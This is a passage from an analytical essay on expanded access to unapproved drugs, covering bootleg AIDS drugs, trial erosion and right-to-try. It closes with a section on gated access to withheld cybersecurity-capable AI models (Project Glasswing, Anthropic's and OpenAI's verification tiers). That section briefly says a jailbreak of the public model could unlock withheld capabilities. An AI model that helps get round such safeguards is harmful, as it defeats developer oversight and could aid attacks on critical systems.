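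So a large underground market grew up after the official route had opened. This may be weaker evidence against the safety-valve claim than it first appears, because The Pharma Letter reported that these users did not qualify for the programmes run by Roche, the manufacturer. To get ddC from Roche, a doctor had to fill in complicated forms certifying that the patient had tried AZT and ddI and that both had failed. The rules became easier at the end of May 1991. Pink Sheet's *Roche's ddC to Continue Expanded Access Under Treatment IND* describes less paperwork, less monitoring and a single national ethics board in place of local ones. Even then, the programme was for people who could not tolerate AZT or ddI, while the demand came from people who wanted to take ddC with AZT.

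In the earlier formula, the share of bootleg users that Roche's programme could draw in was close to zero because it excluded them, whatever they might have preferred. The official supply doesn't seem to have leaked into the underground market either, since the clubs' ddC came from makeshift laboratories. The two systems served different patients, and the good news from the trial enlarged only the underground one.

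Nobody could be sure what was in bootleg ddC. When the FDA tested samples, some contained no ddC and others contained twice the dose on the label. In February 1992 the FDA told the clubs it had inspected to stop shipping ddC at once, according to Pink Sheet's *AIDS buyers clubs*. It did not try to close the clubs. The Los Angeles Times' *Bootleg AIDS Drug Draws FDA Warning* called the agency's warning "an unusual act of cooperation" with illegal sellers.

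In June 1992 the FDA approved ddC for use with AZT, on the condition that further studies confirmed the early results. Michael Botkin, an activist who wrote about AIDS treatment, thought that the underground supply had embarrassed the agency and that its commissioner, David Kessler, was trying to make the clubs unnecessary. This is one critic's interpretation, but the timing is consistent with it, and at least one member of the FDA's advisory committee felt that Kessler clearly wanted the approval.

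Approval removed the mismatch. Doctors could now prescribe ddC of known strength for the use that patients wanted, and insurers had a reason to pay for it. Bootleg sales probably fell, but no count of bootleg users after June 1992 exists to compare with the earlier estimates. The clubs continued to operate. In May 1993 the FDA wrote to the 12 clubs it recognised, telling them to work under a doctor's supervision and not to sell dangerous products, as the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The clubs also sold approved medicines for much less than pharmacies did, and approving another drug does not help patients who came for the lower prices.

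Approval in one country also does not end the underground market in others. Chan's talk *Day Of The Hivid* describes the buyers' club at the AIDS Council of New South Wales, where ddC was again the main product, and blames Australia's own trials and drug regulation.

### Thalidomide

The FDA itself made the safety-valve argument about thalidomide. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in Europe and elsewhere around 1960. The FDA had not approved it, but some 20,000 Americans took it because companies gave it to doctors for "experimental" use. *New Rules for New Drugs* reports that 624 of them were known to be pregnant and that the companies' records were too poor to identify everyone who had received the drug. The paper describes these experiments as closer to marketing than testing. There was almost no control over this permitted access, which shows that permitting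 access to a drug does not ensure that its use is controlled.

Interest in thalidomide revived in 1991, when a scientist at Rockefeller University found that it dampens part of the immune response. AIDS patients wanted it for severe weight loss and painful mouth ulcers. Buyers' clubs in New York and San Francisco began importing it from Brazil, and after reports of the imports the FDA invited several companies to apply to sell the drug, according to *Thalidomide Gets Strict FDA Approval*, a news story reposted by the Media Awareness Project.

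*Thalidomide* (NIH, FDA and CDC, 1997) summarises a public workshop on the drug that the three federal health agencies held in September 1997. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said that severe restrictions might lead to wider use under uncontrolled conditions, and she mentioned buyers' clubs and pill-sharing. Randolph Warren, who was born disabled by the drug and led the Canadian association of thalidomide victims, said its members feared unregulated access even more than regulated sale, although few people had a better reason to want the drug kept off the market.

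The underground trade thus helped bring about the application and shaped the argument over how to sell the drug, but the approval legally rested on trials in patients with a painful complication of leprosy (Woodcock, 1998, *Supervisory Review of NDA 20-785*). In one trial, skin lesions had gone by the eighth day in 75% of thalidomide courses and 25% of aspirin courses. Only about 100 Americans a year develop this complication. But doctors may prescribe a drug for other conditions once it is on sale, so the approval also opened a route for people with AIDS and cancer.

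The FDA approved thalidomide in July 1998, with tighter controls than it had ever imposed on a new drug's distribution. *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) explains that every doctor, pharmacist and patient had to enrol in the manufacturer's programme. For the first three months, the programme admitted only 500 doctors and 500 pharmacies, according to Pink Sheet's *Celgene Thalomid Initial Availability Will Be Limited to 500 Physicians*. Patients received at most 28 days' supply at a time, answered regular surveys and promised not to share the drug. A woman who could become pregnant had to use two methods of birth control, and the FDA (1998) required a negative pregnancy test within the 24 hours before she started. Smuggled thalidomide came with none of these requirements, so each one gave patients some reason to stay with the clubs. James Allen of the American Medical Association told the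 workshop that doctors would probably get round a system with too much paperwork.

There is direct evidence that one patient switched from the underground market to official access. Nancy Paller told the workshop that her son, who had HIV, first took thalidomide smuggled from Brazil and later got it through the FDA's procedure for single patients. He switched before the drug was approved, so the change was due to expanded access.

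It is unclear what happened to the rest of the underground supply. While the FDA was opening official routes to thalidomide, it was also taking legal action against clubs that sold it. New combinations of AIDS drugs, which transformed treatment from 1996, also left fewer patients with the weight loss and ulcers that thalidomide relieved. If the clubs sold less of it after 1998, any of these three changes could be the reason.

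### Laetrile

Unlike AZT, and unlike thalidomide, which worked for some conditions, laetrile did not work at all. It is related to a compound in apricot kernels, and the body can release cyanide from it. Promoters sold it as a cancer treatment, and by the late 1970s tens of thousands of Americans had tried it, many of them at clinics in Mexico. Epstein notes that some of its advocates had ties to the ultraconservative John Birch Society and attacked the FDA on much the same grounds as AIDS activists did a decade later.

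Laetrile had two official or semi-official routes to patients. More than 20 states legalised it, but federal law still barred shipping it between states, so a state law alone could not create much supply. Cancer patients also sued for the right to import it, and a federal judge in Oklahoma let patients bring in a supply for themselves if a doctor swore that they were terminally ill.

The case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Rutherford*. A federal appeals court had reasoned that "safe" and "effective" have no meaning for a person who is dying anyway. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in 1979. Congress had made no exception for the terminally ill, and the Court saw good reasons not to create one. It reasoned that a drug is unsafe even for a dying patient if nothing offsets its risks. It added that doctors can't always tell who is going to die, and that someone who takes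 a worthless drug may pass up one that would have helped. Litigation over other points continued, and the Oklahoma import system lasted until 1987.

Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute sponsored a trial, whose results were published in 1982. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic and three other cancer centres gave 178 patients laetrile, along with the diet and vitamins its promoters recommended. None was cured, and the cancer kept growing in nearly all of them. Some had blood cyanide levels near the lethal range. The trial had no comparison group, which is normally a serious weakness, but it mattered less here because promoters claimed that laetrile shrank tumours, and researchers can check that by measuring them.

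Laetrile's popularity faded in the 1980s. People usually credit the trial, but the earlier Supreme Court decision may also have contributed, as may the death in 1980 of the actor Steve McQueen, who had gone to Mexico for treatment that included laetrile. Some people never stopped believing in it, and sellers still offer it. Legal access probably didn't end the demand, because the state laws and the import system were both in place while laetrile was at its most popular. If anything, they made it look respectable.

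When a drug doesn't work, the best outcome is for people to stop wanting it, and supplying it officially without testing it does nothing to bring that about. The safety-valve claim is incomplete because it takes demand as fixed and covers only where people get the drug.

### Retatrutide and other peptides

A newer market sells peptides, short chains of the building blocks of proteins. Websites offer them as powder in vials labelled "for research use only", and buyers mix and inject it at home. One of the most sought after is retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug from Eli Lilly. In a Phase 2 trial published in 2023, people on the highest dose lost about 24% of their body weight in 48 weeks. The first large Phase 3 result, in December 2025, was even stronger.

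Retatrutide has far more potential users than the AIDS drugs had, and most of them are much less ill. Approved weight-loss drugs already exist, so very few of these people could qualify for expanded access. For nearly everyone, the only official way to get retatrutide during its development was to join a trial.

The FDA responded in December 2024 by sending warning letters to several online peptide shops, arguing that their marketing showed the vials were meant for people, whatever the label said. It has also said that pharmacies may not prepare retatrutide to order. In September 2025 it introduced an import alert that lets officials stop ingredients for this family of drugs at the border unless they come from makers the agency has checked.

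Reliable figures on use and harm are scarce because sellers who pretend that nobody will inject the product do not report side effects, and buyers may never mention it to a doctor. The number of warning letters measures the FDA's effort rather than the size of the market.

Retatrutide therefore can't show whether a broad official route would work, because it never had one while this market was growing. The closest thing to a test is what happened when the legal supply of two approved drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, shrank. During shortages, the FDA let pharmacies make copies of them, often at much lower prices, but it ended that general permission in the spring of 2025. If the safety-valve claim is right, some people who had been buying the copies should then have moved to the grey market. That is plausible, but a rise in peptide sales around then would prove little, because interest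 in the drugs was growing anyway.

### Which conditions favour the valve?

None of these cases includes a measured fall in unofficial use that can be attributed to official access. The best direct evidence is Paller's account of her son, which covers only one patient. The inference that approval shrank the underground market in ddC is fairly strong, because the approved drug offered the same people the same treatment with a reliable dose. The inference for thalidomide is weaker, because the crackdown on the clubs and the change in AIDS treatment could also have reduced unofficial use.

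In both of the more favourable cases, the official route was open to people who were already using the drug unofficially, unlike Roche's first programme for ddC. The official product was also better in a way that users cared about, since a capsule from a club might contain nothing or a double dose. The users were seriously ill, and most were already seeing doctors. Many of those doctors knew about the clubs and had been monitoring patients on bootleg drugs, so they could switch a patient to the official drug with a prescription.

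Enforcement probably helped too, but the FDA used it sparingly. It acted against specific products and left the clubs open, which kept it in contact with the people it wanted to warn. This approach would be harder with peptide websites, which can close and reopen under another name and whose customers often have no doctor involved.

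## Did official access weaken the testing of drugs?

Official access can draw people away from smuggled drugs and still do harm if it stops researchers from finding out whether a drug works. Early access clearly hindered trials in some cases, but in others trials went ahead while thousands of people took the drug outside them.

### How early access can get in the way

Borysowski and Górski (2020) point out in *Ethics framework for treatment use of investigational drugs* that patients who can get a drug elsewhere may avoid a trial because of the extra tests and the risk of being assigned to the comparison group. If half the expected patients stay away, the trial takes twice as long, and a trial for a rare disease may never enroll enough patients. Some trial participants have also received the drug through expanded access during the trial, which makes the groups harder to compare, just as pill-sharing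 did in the AZT trial.

Early access also produces results that can badly mislead. Suppose a treatment does nothing. Half the patients with a disease are fairly fit, and 60% of that half survive for two years, compared with 20% of the frail half, so overall survival is 40%. If doctors offer the treatment only to fit patients, 60% of those treated will survive, and the treatment will seem to have raised survival by 20 percentage points. Treating more patients doesn't correct the error if doctors keep selecting them the same way.

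The manufacturer may lose interest in testing, too. Normally a company needs good trial results before it can sell a drug. If it can already sell the drug at a profit, a trial is expensive and might produce bad results. This is less of a concern with American expanded access, where companies can charge only their direct costs. But Borysowski and Górski warn that a company might use such a programme to promote a new drug to doctors.

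### Bone-marrow transplants for breast cancer

In the 1980s and 1990s, doctors gave chemotherapy at two to ten times the standard dose to thousands of women with breast cancer. These doses destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so doctors first removed some of the patient's marrow or stem cells and returned them afterwards. GAO's *Health Insurance* (1996) estimated that 522 American breast cancer patients had this treatment in 1989 and 4,000 in 1994.

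Nobody knew whether transplants worked better than ordinary chemotherapy for breast cancer. The National Cancer Institute was sponsoring three randomised trials, which together needed about 1,000 women to have transplants and 1,000 to have standard treatment. Two of them were recruiting at about half the planned rate, and the institute had closed a fourth trial because too few women joined. There were enough patients, since about 4,000 women had transplants in 1994 alone, but only about 5% of the breast cancer patients who had transplants were in the randomised trials.

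Insurers made things worse by covering the treatment outside trials. GAO interviewed 12 of them, and 11 considered the treatment experimental or unproven. All 12 covered it anyway, and only one required patients to join a trial. Nine mentioned lawsuits or the threat of them. In 1993 a California jury had awarded $89 million to the husband of a woman whose insurer had refused to pay. The following year the federal government told its employees' insurers, which covered over nine million people, to pay for transplants both inside and outside trials. CancerNetwork's *More Insurers Covering ABMT Despite Lack of Efficacy Data* reports that some insurers paid for transplants outside studies while refusing to pay for patients in trials. The military's health programme, by contrast, covered the treatment only for women who joined one of the randomised trials.

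Meanwhile, uncontrolled results looked very good. CancerNetwork's *Survey Builds Case for Transplants in Breast Cancer* describes a survey that compared 2,601 transplant patients at 42 centres with published results for women on conventional doses. Its author thought it pointed to an advantage for transplants. But transplant centres chose their patients carefully. Relias Media's *Benefits of High-Dose Chemotherapy in Women with Metastatic Breast Cancer* explains that much of the apparent advantage went away when researchers applied the same selection criteria to women who had received ordinary chemotherapy.

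Two of the trials took seven years, instead of the expected three, to enrol about 1,000 women, according to Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation*. Up to five in every hundred patients died from the treatment itself. *High-dose chemotherapy with autologous stem-cell support as adjuvant therapy in breast cancer* (2011) pooled 15 randomised trials with 6,210 women whose cancer had not yet spread to distant organs but was likely to return. Transplants delayed relapse, but the death rate was only 6% lower than with ordinary treatment, with an uncertainty range from 13% lower to 2% higher. The trials therefore rule out the large benefit that had made the treatment popular, though not a small one. For cancer that had spread, Susan G. Komen's *High dose chemotherapy bone marrow transplant for breast cancer treatment* lists six trials with 850 women, which found no difference in overall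 survival.

Data collected outside trials can give the right answer if researchers analyse them well. Duke Health describes a study of women with metastatic cancer, which compared transplant patients from a registry with women who had received standard doses in four clinical trials. Its findings agreed with those of the randomised trials, but it relied on trials for its comparison group.

This is the strongest case for the erosion claim, but it also had the weakest controls. A transplant is a procedure, so it didn't need FDA approval, and no official had to check whether its use would interfere with trials. Expanded access does require that check, but the requirement does not always work.

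### Convalescent plasma

In March 2020, doctors were asking the FDA for permission to treat individual Covid-19 patients with plasma from people who had recovered. One New York institution made 45 requests in two weeks. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes the expanded-access programme that the Mayo Clinic set up to meet this demand. Any American hospital could join. The organisers planned for 5,000 patients, but between April and August they enrolled 105,717, of whom about 95,000 received plasma.

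The programme showed that plasma was fairly safe, since fewer than 1% of patients had serious reactions. But a quarter of the patients died within 30 days, and because the programme had no comparison group, nobody could tell how many would have died without plasma. It also set no minimum antibody level for the plasma, partly because hospitals lacked a convenient test early in the pandemic.

On 23 August the FDA authorised plasma for emergency use, and its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said it had saved 35 of every 100 patients treated. The Hospitalist's *Convalescent plasma actions spark trial recruitment* reports that Hahn apologised after experts pointed out that he had confused a relative reduction with an absolute one. If 20 of 100 patients would otherwise have died, a 35% relative reduction saves seven of them. The 35% figure also came from comparing antibody-rich plasma with antibody-poor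 plasma, so it gave little evidence of how plasma compares with no plasma.

Britain's chief medical officers instead urged hospitals to enrol Covid-19 patients in a few large national trials and discouraged unproven treatments outside them. One of these trials, reported in *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 11,558 patients to usual care with or without antibody-rich plasma. In both groups 24% died within 28 days, and the ratio of the death rates was 1.00 (range of uncertainty 0.93 to 1.07). The trial settled the question for most hospital patients with about a ninth as many people as the American programme had enrolled.

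It is harder to say how far the programme held back American trials. HotAir's *Researchers struggle to finish critical blood plasma studies* (2020) reposted a news report that says many patients and doctors avoided trials because the programme guaranteed them plasma. The report says trials also struggled because the outbreak faded in many cities. Columbia University's trial had enrolled only 67 people when cases in New York fell, according to a copy of the report on News Sniffer. *Convalescent Plasma Treatment in Patients with Covid-19*, a review of 16 randomised trials, found that seven had ended early because of poor recruitment or because they were unlikely to show a benefit. Another stopped after the FDA's emergency authorisation.

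*Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (Gustafson, Patel and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the 2,239 hospitals and other sites in the programme could have run trials instead. Many could not have, as nearly half had not started a trial of any kind in the two years before the pandemic. The programme gave patients at those sites an option they would not otherwise have had. But 1,018 sites (45.5%) had started a randomised trial of a drug or biological product in that period, and only 78 (3.5%) started one for plasma. Experience with other drugs is only a rough guide to whether a hospital could have tested plasma, which was hard to obtain in a standard strength. Still, a tenth of the programme's patients would have been almost enough for a trial the size of RECOVERY.

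Some of the programme's leaders reject the erosion claim. Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023), in *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality*, count two randomised plasma trials before the authorisation and 18 between then and September 2021. They suggest the authorisation encouraged trials by drawing attention to plasma. The count is weak evidence for this, because trials take months and many of those that came out after August 2020 would have done so anyway. RECOVERY, for example, began recruiting for plasma in May 2020 and reported its results in 2021. Many of the trials were also outside the United States, so the authorisation didn't apply to them.

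Experts at an industry meeting drew a more modest lesson, to plan reliable data collection before such a programme starts, according to Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access With COVID Therapeutics Were ‘Worst-Case Scenario’ For Informed Consent*. That would have helped, but better records alone would not have provided a comparison group.

### Tecovirimat for mpox

Something similar happened in 2022 with mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash. The FDA had approved the antiviral tecovirimat for smallpox, a related disease, based on animal studies. When mpox spread in the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supplied the drug through expanded access, and more than 7,000 patients received it. In an early CDC report on 549 of them, patients typically felt better within three days of starting it. This is weak evidence that the drug worked, because most people with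 mpox recover within a few weeks anyway, and they tend to seek treatment when they feel worst.

Two randomised trials then compared tecovirimat with a placebo. One enrolled 597 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who had a more dangerous type of the mpox virus. Tecovirimat did not heal their lesions faster. Only 1.7% of participants died, compared with at least 3.6% of mpox patients nationwide, but the death rate was low in both the tecovirimat and placebo groups, probably because everyone in the trial received good hospital care. Without a placebo group, doctors could easily have credited the drug with halving deaths.

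The other trial, STOMP, opened in the United States in September 2022, when the outbreak there was already shrinking. It stopped enrolling in late 2024, after an interim analysis found that the drug neither sped up healing nor reduced pain. Expanded access probably reduced enrollment in STOMP, but so did the fall in cases, and nobody has separated the two effects. The late start did at least as much damage, because doctors had treated thousands of people before the first patient could join the trial, and few of those cases could help show whether the drug worked.

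### ddI and other evidence against erosion

The AIDS drug ddI is the best-known example on the other side. Its trials began recruiting at about the time the parallel-track programme opened, and far more people soon signed up for the programme than for the trials. Newspapers reported fears that the trials would fail, but they filled. One of them assigned 913 people who had been taking AZT either to stay on it or to switch to one of two doses of ddI. Those who switched to the lower dose had fewer new AIDS-related illnesses and deaths than those who stayed on AZT. Meanwhile, thousands of others received ddI outside the trials.

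This seems to support Delaney's view that trials don't need to be the only source of a drug. But the programme was only for people who could not join a trial, so it did not compete with the trial for most potential participants. The trial's comparison group also got AZT, the standard treatment, rather than a placebo, which made joining less risky. The ddI case shows that a large programme can run beside a trial if the two draw on different patients. Nobody tested what would have happened if all patients could have chosen between them.

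Harms in expanded access also seldom disrupt a drug's development, despite companies' fears. Borysowski and Górski report that such harms extremely rarely lead the FDA to put trials on hold. The FDA counted two such holds from 2005 to 2014, out of more than 10,000 requests. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* (Miller, Ross and colleagues, 2017) examined 398 registered programmes and found that the FDA had approved 160 of the 210 drugs they supplied, or 76%. These figures are reassuring, though they partly reflect how late in development most programmes open.

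### When expanded access supplies the evidence

Occasionally, expanded-access data make up much of the case for approval. Uridine triacetate is an antidote to overdoses of certain chemotherapy drugs. The FDA approved it in 2015 based on data from 135 patients, most of whom had received it through expanded access. After 30 days, 96% of all 135 patients were alive, whereas most people in earlier records of such overdoses had died. A randomised trial would have meant withholding the antidote from people who were likely to die without it.

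In 2022 the FDA approved alpelisib for a group of rare disorders that cause parts of the body to overgrow. Researchers reviewed the medical records of patients who had received the drug through compassionate use. Of 37 patients whose scans they could assess, 10 had growths that shrank by at least a fifth. These growths hardly ever shrink by themselves, so shrinkage in even 27% of patients was informative. The approval was provisional and required further evidence.

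In both cases doctors knew what would usually happen without treatment, and the drug's effect stood out against it. Neither condition held for the transplants, plasma or tecovirimat. Survival with breast cancer varies greatly among women, most hospital patients with Covid-19 recovered, and mpox normally clears up on its own.

Such approvals are exceptions. According to Citeline, the FDA's 2025 guidance says that expanded-access data rarely change an approval decision, though they can add to what is known about a drug's safety. Most programmes publish no results. Of the 398 that Miller and colleagues studied, only 8 (2%) had reported results in the public trial registry.

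### Medicinal cannabis in Australia

Australia's schemes for access to unapproved medicines became a market for medicinal cannabis. Doctors can prescribe unapproved medicines through the Special Access Scheme, usually one patient at a time, or as authorised prescribers for a group of patients. The schemes are meant for patients whom approved medicines don't help, but they became the normal way to get medicinal cannabis after Australia legalised it in 2016.

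The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's drug regulator, has fully approved only two cannabis medicines, one for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis and one for severe forms of epilepsy. By 2025, suppliers were offering more than 1,000 unapproved products, mostly for conditions such as chronic pain, anxiety and insomnia. Australians spent about A$400 million on medicinal cannabis in the first half of 2024. In July 2025 the agency that regulates health practitioners said eight of them had each issued more than 10,000 prescriptions in six months, and one had issued more than 17,000. A month later the TGA began a review of whether its rules for these products still protected patients.

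The suppliers have little reason to pay for large trials. They can sell their products without proving that they work, and a company that did prove it would also help competitors with similar products. Companies also struggle to patent plant extracts, so they would probably have run few trials even without the scheme. But companies usually can't sell a drug without testing it, and the scheme removed that penalty.

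The epilepsy medicine is cannabidiol, a purified cannabis compound sold as Epidiolex in the United States. From 2014, its maker supplied it free to several hundred American patients through expanded access while also running randomised trials, and the FDA approved it in 2018. The company had a distinct product to protect, which most cannabis suppliers don't, but it also could not make money in the United States until its trials succeeded.

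### Could Montana's scheme produce better evidence?

Supporters of Montana's new right-to-try market argue that it will help trials. Anzinger (2026), in *Right–to-Try Does Not Undermine Clinical Trials*, says that biotech companies can't raise money without data from patients and can't collect the data without money. Early sales would provide both. If a drug seemed not to work, the company could drop it before wasting money on a big trial. If it looked promising, it would attract investors and trial volunteers.

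Anzinger has a stake in the outcome. According to Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State*, he helped write the Montana law. *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* reports that he also founded Infinita, the organisation that launched the state's first review board. A company under Infinita's umbrella runs the board and pays the board's members from companies' application fees. Anzinger told Hamzelou that the members' decisions will be independent.

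His argument is strongest for patients whom trials turn away. The article in Pharmaceutical Executive cites a study of 38 trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, whose criteria would have excluded about 60% of patients at diagnosis. Treating such people doesn't take anyone out of a trial, and may show how a drug behaves in sicker patients. But Montana's scheme also lets patients who could join a trial buy the drug instead.

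The article's main statistic, that at least two-thirds of trials fail for reasons other than poor safety or efficacy results, is less convincing. It comes from a study of 905 trials that stopped early, 68% of them for reasons unrelated to their data. The study leaves out every trial that ran to the end and showed that the drug didn't work. The most common reason for stopping was that too few patients had enrolled, which is a poor reason to give patients another way to get the drug.

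The larger difficulty is that a company can't reliably tell working drugs from useless ones by watching paying customers. ALS progresses much faster in some people than in others, and people who can afford to travel to a clinic may be fitter than average. Transplant doctors had thousands of patients and still misjudged whether the treatment worked. A dramatic effect would be obvious, as it was with uridine triacetate, but most drugs don't have one. A company with customers may also be reluctant to stop selling after disappointing results. Anzinger accepts that patients may be unhappy when a company ends early access because it needs them for a controlled trial.

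Anzinger asks the FDA to promise not to act against the state schemes and to explain how companies could use the resulting data in their applications. The second request is sensible, because the FDA could then insist on standard measurements and complete follow-up. Goodwin's *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments* (2026) lists data quality and the effect on trial recruitment as open questions. The scheme is too new to have produced results that could answer them.

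### When can access and testing coexist?

Whether official access weakens a trial seems to depend mostly on when access begins. Most American programmes open so late that trials have few patients left to enrol. But plasma and tecovirimat reached thousands of patients before the decisive trials had properly begun. This is especially harmful in an epidemic, because there may be no patients left by the time a trial is ready. Officials can avoid the problem by opening the trial before access begins, or on the same day.

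The size of an access programme matters because a trial can easily spare a few patients but may not be able to spare thousands. Most expanded-access requests are for one person, and nobody has shown that these requests slow trials. The plasma programme, however, grew to 21 times its planned size without anyone adding a comparison group. Requiring officials to reconsider a programme's design at a fixed point would be a simple safeguard.

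Restricting access to people who can't join a trial protected the ddI studies, but if a hospital isn't running a trial, all its patients qualify, so it has less reason to start one. Gustafson and colleagues suspect that some well-equipped hospitals chose the plasma programme because it was easier than research. They suggest designs that require less work from each hospital, such as having whole hospitals switch between treatments in a random order. RECOVERY also kept its paperwork short so that busy doctors in ordinary hospitals could take part.

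Requiring doctors to collect data, as France does, does not supply a comparison group. When a drug is scarce, officials could create a comparison group by allocating the drug by lottery and following everyone who entered, including those who lost. This would be fairer than favoring patients with well-connected doctors, and it would not reduce the number of patients treated, because the shortage already limits that number.

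## Who may use AI models withheld from the public, and on what terms?

Anyone who wants to use a withheld AI model has to persuade its developer and, since June 2026, sometimes the US government too. A patient who wants an unapproved drug also has to persuade the manufacturer first, but drug companies rarely have to worry, as AI developers do, that the applicant will use the product to harm somebody else.

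RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, traces selective access to AI models back to 2019. That year OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages and shared it with selected partners, partly because it feared that people would use the technology for disinformation. By May 2025 Anthropic was exempting a few users from the filters that block dangerous output, after checking that each organisation was legitimate, followed the company's policies and protected its systems. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld an entire model from the public.

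### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker crash a system or break into it. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so early use cost the participants little or nothing.

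On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

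The stated purpose was to give defenders a head start on finding and fixing the flaws in their software. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards.

This aim is different from that of a safety valve. A bank or a water company would probably never have bought a stolen account, so giving it a legal one hardly reduces uncontrolled use. It is fairer to judge the programme by whether its members fix their software in time. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but Anthropic acknowledged that people could not check, report and patch them as fast as the model found them. The head start gives no protection against a flaw until someone patches it, and attackers have a strong reason to steal the list of known flaws.

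### One model, two sets of permissions

Mythos Preview was a separate model that the public could not use. But on 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Their current successors, which cost the same, are also one model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos differ in how they handle risky requests. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request to write an exploit, which is code that attacks a system through a vulnerability, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 normally answers instead. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains. Users with access to Mythos can get an answer from the stronger model if their permissions cover the request, and Anthropic withholds that permission from other users.

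This makes access easier to adjust, because Anthropic can change the safeguards on a model it has already released. It did so with Fable 5, whose updated biology safeguards interrupt harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than the originals, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic also started letting the public search for software vulnerabilities but still redirected requests to write exploits.

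To use Mythos Preview, an outsider needed an authorised account or a copy of the weights, but anyone with a Fable account can already send requests to a system that contains the withheld capability. Only the safeguards prevent them from using it. A jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards, could turn Fable into something close to Mythos for as long as it worked. The US government cited a suspected jailbreak when it intervened in June.

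OpenAI uses both methods. It lowers safeguards on its ordinary models for approved users and offers specialised cybersecurity models that other customers can't select.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Glasswing members were invited or had lobbied for a place, while the Cyber Verification Program takes applications. The programme began in April 2026 by reducing safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude blocked its author's work one morning and that Anthropic approved the author for the programme that afternoon.

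On 6 October Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
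| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier. All tiers forbid extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also supply their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that attacking systems is the applicant's job. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show a recent test report, contract or client reference. A fraudster could fake some of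 this, but it would take time and leave evidence.

Applicants must also protect their own accounts, which is sensible because people have used Mythos Preview without authorisation. Defense Access requires them to use a second login check and to replace their access keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

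By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for its clients needs separate approval for each service.

In April only about 50 organisations could use Mythos. By October, Defense Access let independent researchers apply with a passport and a paid account, and they could hope for an answer in two days. Such researchers are far more likely than a large bank to try a jailbreak or borrow an account, so Defense Access seems better suited than Glasswing to drawing people away from uncontrolled use. But Anthropic presents it as a way to let professionals work with fewer interruptions, and its terms give no figures for applications or refusals. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people the programme has served, or how many of them had previously been getting round the safeguards.

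### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme was first called Trusted Access for Cyber. In June 2026 OpenAI described it as the "governance model" for Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products, so the change to Daybreak Trusted Access was more a renaming than a replacement. At that time users could get the ordinary GPT-5.5, a version of it that refused fewer requests, or GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had built for authorised attacks.

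Access for approved users now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work and is open to organisations and individuals aged 18 or over. Daybreak Red covers advanced security tests and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra. Users need Red for reduced safeguards on Astra. Red also includes the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, while the more capable GPT-6 Cyber requires additional approval.

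Anthropic will consider giving an independent researcher access to its strongest model for defensive work, while OpenAI will lower safeguards for such a researcher only on weaker models.

After a company is approved for Daybreak, an administrator still has to enable it for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user also has to switch it on. This keeps the company's other staff and its customers from using the extra permissions by accident. Members may not resell access, pass on other people's requests or build Daybreak into anything they sell, though OpenAI has a separate programme for partners with outside customers.

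### What the developers can see

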